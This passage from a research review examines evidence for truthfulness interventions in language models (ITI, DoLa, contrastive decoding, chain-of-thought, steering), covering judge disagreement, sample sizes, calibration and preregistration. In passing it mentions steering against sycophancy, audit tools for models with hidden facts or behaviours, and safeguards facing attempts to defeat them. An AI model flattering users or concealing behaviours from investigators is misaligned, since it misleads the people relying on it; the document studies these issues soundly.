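ITI raised Llama's score by 13 points on TruthfulQA, the benchmark it had learned from, but did not improve its scores on the other two. On Qwen, it lowered the score even on TruthfulQA. Llama's gain may come from the style of TruthfulQA answers, from better handling of misconceptions, or from overlap between the fitting and test questions. In any of these cases, the TruthfulQA score alone would badly overstate how much ITI helps with other questions.

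### Judges that disagree

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of method. Sun had the same two sets of answers marked in three ways:

| Judge | Greedy decoding | TRACE-LD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed rubric | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

The rubric raised the greedy score by 24 points, although Sun writes that prompt wording shifts scores by 7. It raised the scores of both sets of answers by similar amounts, so the comparison between them hardly changed. The Qwen judge scored the greedy answers higher than the default Llama judge did, and the adapter's answers lower. A 21-point gap is too large to be sampling error, even on 100 questions, so the two judges must be scoring by different standards.

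Sun has no human labels for these answers and so cannot determine which judge is more accurate. Sun reports this three-way comparison only for the adapter. The scores for ITI, DoLa and the reasoning prompts appear to come from the default Llama judge, and a different judge might have ranked them differently.

Judges in other recent papers are given different information. In *Listen to the Layers* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with TruthfulQA's reference answers. The prompts in *The Truth Stays in the Family* include only the question and answer, so GPT-5.1 has to score the answer from 0 to 1 using what it learned in training. If the model being tested learned the same misconception, the judge may accept a false answer as true.

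### ITI, DoLa and contrastive decoding

Sun tested the three established methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives percentages of answers. The last column is the difference between the "true" and "both" columns.

| Method | True | Informative | Both | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 | 7 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 | 7 |
| ITI, strength 1 | 68 | 65 | 56 | 12 |
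| Contrastive decoding, strength 0.1 | 84 | 76 | 66 | 18 |
| Contrastive decoding, strength 0.5 | 93 | 61 | 57 | 36 |
| Contrastive decoding, strength 2.0 | 93 | 42 | 40 | 53 |

These results are weak evidence that DoLa and ITI don't work on this model. The comparison used 100 questions, so if each method changed about as many verdicts as the adapter did, DoLa's true effect could be from −10 to +8 points and ITI's from −12 to +6. Gains as large as those in the original papers look unlikely, but the test could easily miss a useful gain of 5 points.

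Sun's reporting of these two methods is also inconsistent. The paper lists ITI's change as −2, but ITI's score of 56% is 3 points below the greedy score of 59%. It gives DoLa's best score as 58%, but a separate account of the seven settings lists scores of 58 to 60% and describes them all as worse than greedy decoding at about 61%. Greedy decoding scored that 61% on the full benchmark but 59% on the 100 questions, so if the DoLa scores come from those questions, the best setting beat it by a point.

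Sun rewrote both methods, explaining that the official code doesn't support Llama 3. That is wrong for ITI, whose official repository has included Llama 3 results since August 2024. Sun tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, so if the rewritten version uses the same scale as the original, Sun never tested ITI at its usual strength of 15. Sun also doesn't report running the new code on LLaMA-7B first, which would have shown whether it could reproduce the known gains.

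The contrastive decoding results are more useful because the changes are larger. Increasing the strength from 0.1 to 2.0 raised the share of answers judged true from 84% to 93% but cut the share judged informative from 76% to 42%. For every 100 questions, the model gave 9 fewer answers judged untrue, but also 26 fewer that were both true and informative. Sun concludes that stronger contrast makes the model more cautious without making it more accurate. This result illustrates why Huang's (2026) review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, insists on measuring factual correctness and informativeness separately.

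At a strength of 0.1, however, contrastive decoding beat greedy decoding in all three columns, and its combined score of 66% was higher than the 61% Sun measured at a temperature of 0.3. Sun included only the 0.5 setting in the main comparison and concluded that no established or learned method beat the temperature baseline. The 7-point lead over greedy decoding could be chance if the sweep used the same 100 questions, and choosing the best of several strengths exaggerates it. Still, this was the most promising result for any of the three methods, and Sun didn't test that setting on the full benchmark.

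### Prompts that make the model reason

Most of Sun's largest gains came from chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason before it answers. The table shows changes relative to greedy decoding.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Chain of thought | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Self-critique | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
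| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chain of thought | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Self-critique | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |

The 12.0-point gain for chain of thought almost certainly comes from 200 questions, although Sun lists it beside scores from all 817. The same rise, from 61.0% to 73.0%, appears in a smaller test of reasoning prompts. Sun also describes self-critique as the only method to reach statistical significance on the full benchmark, which couldn't be right if chain of thought had gained 12 points there.

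The smaller test seems to have been unusually favourable to prompts of this kind. Self-critique had a net gain of 25 questions out of 200 (12.5 points) on that test, and the same net gain of 25 questions on the full benchmark of 817. If the 200 questions are part of the 817 and Sun used the same prompt, self-critique had no net gain on the other 617. A random sample of 200 should have shown a net gain of about 6, and 25 would be extremely unlikely. Either the 200 questions were unrepresentative or something else differed between the two tests.

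Chain of thought added 24 correct answers in the smaller test. If its benefit was concentrated in the same way, its gain on the full benchmark would be only about 3 points. The gain might be much larger, but finding out would require running the other questions.

Some of Qwen's HaluEval scores have a similar problem. Sun gives the sample size as 500, but chain of thought scored 68.5%, which would be 342.5 correct answers. The score probably comes from fewer questions. Even so, a gain of almost 30 points is too big to be sampling error.

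Sun tested whether chain of thought helps only because it makes answers longer. A version that told the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences scored 75%, with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding. This rules out extra length as the cause, but brevity could help, since a short answer contains fewer statements that might be false. The limit of 64 tokens also left little room for reasoning. A prompt that asked for a short answer and no reasoning would separate the effect of brevity from that of reasoning.

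The critique step in self-critique doesn't seem to matter. The model scored 73.5% when asked to rewrite its answer without criticising it first, the same as with the full procedure. When asked only to verify its answer, it scored 8%, because it tended to reply with only a yes or no.

Other tests of chain of thought produced results that differ from Sun's and from each other. In *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, chain of thought raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 9 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 11.5 on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but raised HaluEval accuracy by less than 2 points on either model. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it barely changed the TruthfulQA truth score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which went from 65.7% to 65.9%. A related prompt, which breaks a question into smaller ones, raised that model's score by 8 points but lowered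 Mistral-7B-Instruct's by 5. On a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, chain of thought cut the truth score from 56% to 21%.

Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have, and it can lead the model to a wrong answer even when it has the fact. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. On TriviaQA, thinking corrected some wrong answers but also changed some right answers to wrong ones. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models hallucinated more on TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks after large-scale training on long reasoning. That result concerns training rather than prompting, but it is another reason not to assume that more reasoning means fewer false statements.

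Methods that generate more text should also be compared with baselines that generate as much. Huang makes this point about decoders that can revise earlier tokens, and it also applies to self-critique, which writes a second answer. In *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, sampling 20 answers and keeping the most consistent one raised Llama's TruthfulQA accuracy from 24.5% to 39%, slightly more than ITI did. However, all the methods there sampled at a temperature of 0.9, so some of that gain may come from reducing the randomness this adds.

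### Other comparisons of several methods

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on four instruction-tuned models. They used TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores, which avoid the problem of choosing a judge. These are some of their MC1 results:

| Model | Unmodified | DoLa, lower layers | DoLa, upper layers | CAA | ROSE |
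|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 56.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.7 | 30.7 | 31.0 | 33.5 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 41.1 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 44.3 | 53.1 |

DoLa never gained more than 0.3 points, which agrees with Sun's result and with the earlier retest across ten models. Si and colleagues suspect that the original tests showed larger gains because their prompts included worked examples.

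The CAA vector, which targets sycophancy, raised scores by 2 to 3 points on the three Llama models but made open-ended answers much worse. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers out of 10, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 7.5 to 4.8 and Mistral from 8.2 to 1.7. Si and colleagues applied the vector at a strength of 2, twice that used in the original hallucination results, so a weaker setting might have done less harm.

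ROSE is the main exception to the poor results for decoding methods. It contrasts the model's predictions with its predictions under a prompt designed to bring out bad behaviour, and it raised MC1 by 3 to 14 points. But ROSE was designed for safety, and a general shift towards caution or denial can raise multiple-choice scores without improving the model's grasp of the facts. Another safety method, a prompt that makes the model analyse the user's intentions before answering, raised MC1 by 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

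ROSE also lowered that model's MMLU accuracy from 45% to 29%, not far above guessing. Si and colleagues' MMLU baselines are low (Llama-2-7B-Chat scored below chance), so their prompt may have made the drop larger. MT-Bench ratings changed much less under ROSE, and rose slightly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

*SteeringSafety* searched for the best layer and strength for each of five steering methods, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for its mixed results. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, steering hardly reduced hallucination on Gemma-2-2B or the Qwen models. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAA and one other method improved accuracy by roughly half over the baseline. Sun likewise found that results depended more on the pairing of model and benchmark than on how sophisticated the method was.

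## What evidence a claimed truthfulness gain needs

In Sun's tests, the same adapter gained 7.5 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct under one set of conditions and lost 2 under another, so a reported gain means little without the conditions under which it was measured. Several researchers who retested these methods have proposed requirements for future claims, but their lists overlap only partly because each is based on the errors its authors had found.

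### The proposed standards

| Requirement | Proposed by | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Test written answers, in the setting of the intended use | Pres and colleagues | A gain that exists only in multiple choice |
| Check the probabilities behind the text | Pres and colleagues | An effect that comes and goes with the random seed |
| Score different behaviours on one scale | Pres and colleagues | An easy behaviour that makes a method look good |
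| Compare with the unmodified model | Pres and colleagues | Credit for what the model already did |
| Report the overlap between training and test questions | Sun | Memorised answers |
| Use judges from several families and at least two marking prompts | Sun | The preferences of one judge |
| Beat simple sampling settings | Sun | A gain available from changing the temperature |
| Score answers of similar length, and answers that aren't refusals, separately | Sun | Changes in length or caution that look like accuracy |
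| Give paired intervals and repeat with three seeds | Sun | Chance |
| Beat greedy decoding and unstructured noise | Bendre and colleagues | A gain from less random decoding, or from any disturbance |
| Fix the amount of disturbance, and set strengths without seeing the target score | Luo and colleagues | Unequal doses and hidden tuning |
| Plot the effect of many vectors against their similarity to the real one | Luo and colleagues | A claim about one direction when many others work |
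| Measure how closely the controls resemble the vector | Luo and colleagues | Controls too similar to reveal a difference |
| Report likelihood, specificity, reversal and accuracy separately | Luo and colleagues | A shift in likelihood presented as more right answers |
| Show that the test can detect a planted effect | Luo and colleagues | A weak test that makes a method look useless |
| Test many models and tasks | Da Silva and colleagues | A quirk of one model |

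Pres and colleagues use the example of a model steered towards short-sighted choices to show why probabilities need checking. The model had to complete a sentence about taking a new car now or waiting a year for a better one. "Latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 as the first word of its answer. The model produced "latter" and chose to wait, so the steering appeared to fail, but another random draw could easily have produced the opposite choice.

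The lists differ on how to mark answers. Sun asks for agreement between judge models. Luo and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings and stopped relying on it when it scored 0.56, below the 0.80 they had required. The human check is the better standard, because two judge models can share a misconception. Pres and colleagues avoid judges by measuring the likelihoods of prepared answers. But in Luo and colleagues' test with mistaken and correct users, DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed when scored on likelihoods and passed when scored on its written answers. A claim about what users will read should be judged by the written answers.

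Da Silva and colleagues chose the DoLa settings that scored best on the test itself, which Luo and colleagues' rules forbid. Each approach suits its purpose. Choosing settings this way favors the method, so a failure is convincing but a success isn't.

Luo and colleagues likewise want different evidence for positive and negative claims. Only negative claims need the planted effect and the audit of the controls. A test is harder to pass when its controls resemble the vector or its sensitivity is low, so neither problem undermines a method that passes.

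None of these lists requires a check for side effects, so a complete protocol has to add one.

### Stating the claim and freezing the settings

A testable claim specifies the model, the task, the score, the comparison and the smallest gain that would matter. "Our method improves truthfulness" specifies none of these. A testable version is "On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raises the share of true and informative answers to new questions by at least 2 points over the best simple prompt". Pres and colleagues recommend stating what the steered model's output must be like for the steering to count as a success.

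The researcher tunes the method on development questions, records the settings and then runs the final test once. Otherwise, the researcher could try many combinations and report the best result. With 32 layers, five strengths, three judges and three metrics, there are 1,440 possible results, and some will look good by chance.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their questions and metrics are fixed. Tests of inference-time interventions fall between the two, since the questions are fixed but the layer, strength,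 prompt and judge usually aren't.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Vaccaro's preregistration template covers the exact model version, any quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), the full prompts, the judge's version and instructions, and how refusals are treated. It also includes the number of prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, because someone who tries fifteen prompts, even in good faith, may choose one that happened to favour the method.

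### Models, held-out tasks and sham versions

Da Silva and colleagues found no feature of a model's architecture that predicted whether DoLa would work, so a result on one or two models is weak evidence about others. The test should include several model families, including instruction-tuned models, and at least one task not used to build or tune the method. Researchers should choose the models and tasks before seeing any results and report each separately, because an average can hide a model that the method harms.

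The intervention also needs to be compared with simple baselines, namely greedy decoding, a low temperature, a prompt that just asks for accuracy and, if the method needs extra computation, a prompt that uses about as much. If one of these does as well, there is little practical reason to use the intervention.

A sham version keeps the intervention's machinery but removes the part that is supposed to make answers more truthful. The earlier retests suggest a suitable one for each kind of method:

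| Method | Sham version | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ITI or CAA | A random vector that disturbs unrelated text equally | Any disturbance would do |
| ITI or CAA | A vector for negation or disagreement | The gain comes from style |
| DoLa | A constant added to every logit, with the same scoring | The scoring favours long answers |
| Contrastive decoding | The plausibility constraint alone | The gain comes from less random decoding |
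| Contrastive decoding | One constant shift towards "yes" or "no" | The method only rebalances the answers |

The pipeline also needs a control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so any measured difference must be noise. It adapts an earlier method by Kaplan, which also included changes with a known effect that the test should detect. A truthfulness test could include both checks by scoring two sets of answers from the unmodified model, then a set in which someone has corrected a known number of errors.

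### Calibrating the judge

A judge's errors don't cancel out if the intervention changes them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the basic relationship:

judge's score = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

θ is the true share of correct answers, q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. With a sample of answers that people have marked, a researcher can estimate q₁ and q₀ and solve for θ:

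θ = (judge's score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose steering makes a model's answers sound more authoritative but no more accurate, and the judge then misses more of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented:

| | True θ | q₁ | q₀ | Judge's score | Corrected with the unmodified model's q₁ and q₀ | Corrected with its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 62% | 60% | 60% |
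| Steered | 60% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 66% | 66% | 60% |

The judge's scores show a gain of 4 points where there is none. Reusing the judge's error rates from the unmodified model's answers raises this false gain to nearly 6 points, so people have to mark a sample of answers from both versions of the model.

Fiedler found a real case of this when comparing two models on biology questions. The denominator in the correction, called J, is 0 for a judge no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. For one judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler didn't test steered models, but in the human check of ACT on LLaMA-7B, the judge's score was nearly right for the original answers and 10 points too high for the steered ones.

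The human-marked calibration sample is also a source of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both that sample and the test answers.

### Abstention and side effects

A paper that claims a truthfulness gain should report the shares of answers that are correct, wrong and declined. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, and an intervention changes these counts to 60, 15 and 25. The share of responses without a false statement rises from 70% to 85%, although the model gives no more correct answers. That could be valuable in a medical tool but of little use in a quiz app. Readers can't judge this from the 15-point gain alone, because the same gain could come from more correct answers.

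To rule out serious side effects, researchers need to set the largest acceptable loss in performance in advance and then show that the true loss is probably smaller. Luo and colleagues did this when they tested whether steering harmed answers to users who were already right. "No significant loss" is much weaker evidence, because a small enough test will produce that result for almost any intervention. The checks should cover general ability, closely related behaviour, and misleading or hostile inputs.

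### How many questions a 2-point gain takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between two models question by question. This removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. When each question has one pass-or-fail answer from each version of the model, it reduces to roughly:

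n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × c / δ²

Here c is the share of questions on which the verdict changes in either direction, and δ is the gain to detect. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.

Sun's adapter changed about 20% of the verdicts. To detect a 2-point gain with a method like that:

n = 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.02² ≈ 3,900 questions

A 2-point gain on 3,900 questions, almost five times as many as TruthfulQA has, would mean about 429 wins and 351 losses. The net gain of 78 has a standard error of about 28, so it is 2.8 standard errors above zero.

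| Share of verdicts that change | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 600 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 900 |

The same figures apply to side effects. If an intervention does no harm but changes 10% of the verdicts, a researcher needs about 7,800 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 1-point loss.

An imperfect judge further increases the number of questions needed. If the judge's J is 0.7 for both versions of the model, a true gain of 2 points shows up as only 1.4 points in its scores. If 20% of verdicts change between versions, the test needs about 8,000 questions, before allowing for error in the calibration.

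Rewording existing questions doesn't make up for having too few. Five versions of each TruthfulQA question would make 4,085 prompts, but a model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, and on one reading benchmark these were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. Image hallucination tests such as POPE, which asks six questions about each picture, need similar treatment.

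Adding new questions from other benchmarks reduces noise, although the result is then an average over different tasks. If the model samples its answers, drawing several per question also reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, drawing ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. Bendre and colleagues ask for a greedy baseline, which is compatible with this advice because they want greedy decoding as a rival method that a developer could use instead. A good test compares both versions of the model at the temperature users will get, and adds greedy decoding as another baseline.

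### Matching the evidence to the use

The claim that an intervention improves a benchmark score is the most modest and needs the least evidence. Frozen settings, simple baselines, a sound judge and a paired confidence interval are enough, as long as the claim names the model and the benchmark. The researcher doesn't have to show that the vector represents truth.

An audit tool can be useful even if it makes ordinary answers considerably worse, because an investigator can check whatever it brings out. Tests should measure how many hidden facts or behaviours investigators find with the tool, compared with prompting and with no tool. They should also include models that have no hidden facts or behaviours, because a tool that produced only false confessions, as steering did in Basani and colleagues' trial, would waste an investigator's time.

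For a claim about what a model represents, whether a gain is specific to truth matters more than its size. Even half a point could be informative if it were specific to truth, but a 10-point gain would show nothing if a vector for disagreement produced it too. The claim depends most on the structured controls, the comparison of many directions, and the prompts in which the user is sometimes right. Even together, these can't show that one vector is the model's representation of truth, since vectors that point in substantially different directions can have much of the same effect.

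A deployed safeguard needs the most evidence, because the mix of inputs from users differs from the mix in a benchmark. The net effect of Goyal and Daumé's vectors, for example, would depend on how often users' documents contain the answer, which a benchmark can't measure. Tests therefore have to cover the kinds of input that the tuning data lacked, such as long conversations, irrelevant documents, other languages and attempts to defeat the safeguard.

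Tests also have to use the deployed model, with its system prompt, decoding settings and quantization. Further training can change what a steering vector does, so a model update requires new tests and perhaps a new vector. Inputs will also keep changing after release, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world use.

### Objections to strict tests

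Strict tests can miss small but real effects. Luo and colleagues' full test requires a vector to pass six comparisons. If a useful vector had an 80% chance of passing each one, and the results were independent, it would pass all six only 26% of the time. The results are probably related, so the true figure should be higher, but nobody has measured it. Their first attempt couldn't have succeeded, because with 100 control vectors of each kind, the lowest possible adjusted p-value was 0.03, above their threshold of 0.01.

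Papers should report the size of each effect with its uncertainty interval. They should treat a test that finds no significant effect as inconclusive unless it could have detected an effect large enough to be useful, as Bendre and colleagues' test of VCD could.

Saturated benchmarks can also hide gains. Raising a score from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of the errors, which could matter a great deal, but it looks trivial beside the older 30-point gains. The best solution is to use harder questions. Testing only on questions the model got wrong is misleading, because even random changes to its answers can only raise the score. The test set should also include questions the model got right, in known proportions.

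The full protocol is expensive, but parts of it need little computing. Bendre and colleagues ran all their experiments, including the noise and constant-shift controls, on a single mid-range graphics processor. Luo and colleagues' comparison of control vectors takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor once the activations are stored. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered intervals. Human marking costs more, and Luo and colleagues needed 4,104 ratings for one part of their study. A researcher can run the less demanding controls first and pay for human marking only if the gain holds up.

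Lack of access to closed models is harder to overcome. Outside researchers can test prompts on a closed model, but only the developer and anyone it gives access to can test a steering vector. Until they do, any claim about the vector's effect on that model is an extrapolation from open models, and the record of transfer between models gives little reason to trust it.

### Preregistration and replication in practice

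*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues don't require preregistration and recommends that they do. It acknowledges that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, though researchers who have used it generally recommend it. Vaccaro cites early evidence from other fields that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration limits selective reporting.

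Some machine learning researchers already preregister their work. Luo and colleagues kept their original negative verdict on Qwen3-14B even after a later analysis changed how they interpreted one control. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a paper on how models learn rules during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also reserves three training runs, with their results still unexamined, for a later replication.

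Official guidance has begun to cover the statistics. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), shows how to separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate the difficulty of each question. A second NIST document, still a draft in March 2026, sets out voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

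Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the largest machine learning conferences have no good way to attach corrections to papers they have accepted. Critics often turn to blogs or smaller venues, where few people see their work. In one of their examples, a published critique had 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. They propose a conference track for refutations, with the same prestige as ordinary papers.

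NeurIPS, one of those conferences, has since taken a step in that direction by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for 2026. *MLRC 2026* describes failures to reproduce a result as no less valuable than confirmations. Accepted papers appear in a journal, not in the conference proceedings. The track's NeurIPS page limits it to claims published since 2025, which excludes the original ITI and DoLa papers.

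Automation may make replication take much less work. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face asks coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper from ICML, another large conference, and publish a log of their work. This could catch missing code and numbers that don't reproduce. It would be less likely to catch an error in how researchers calculated a score, such as DoLa's missing softmax, because the published score still reproduces exactly.
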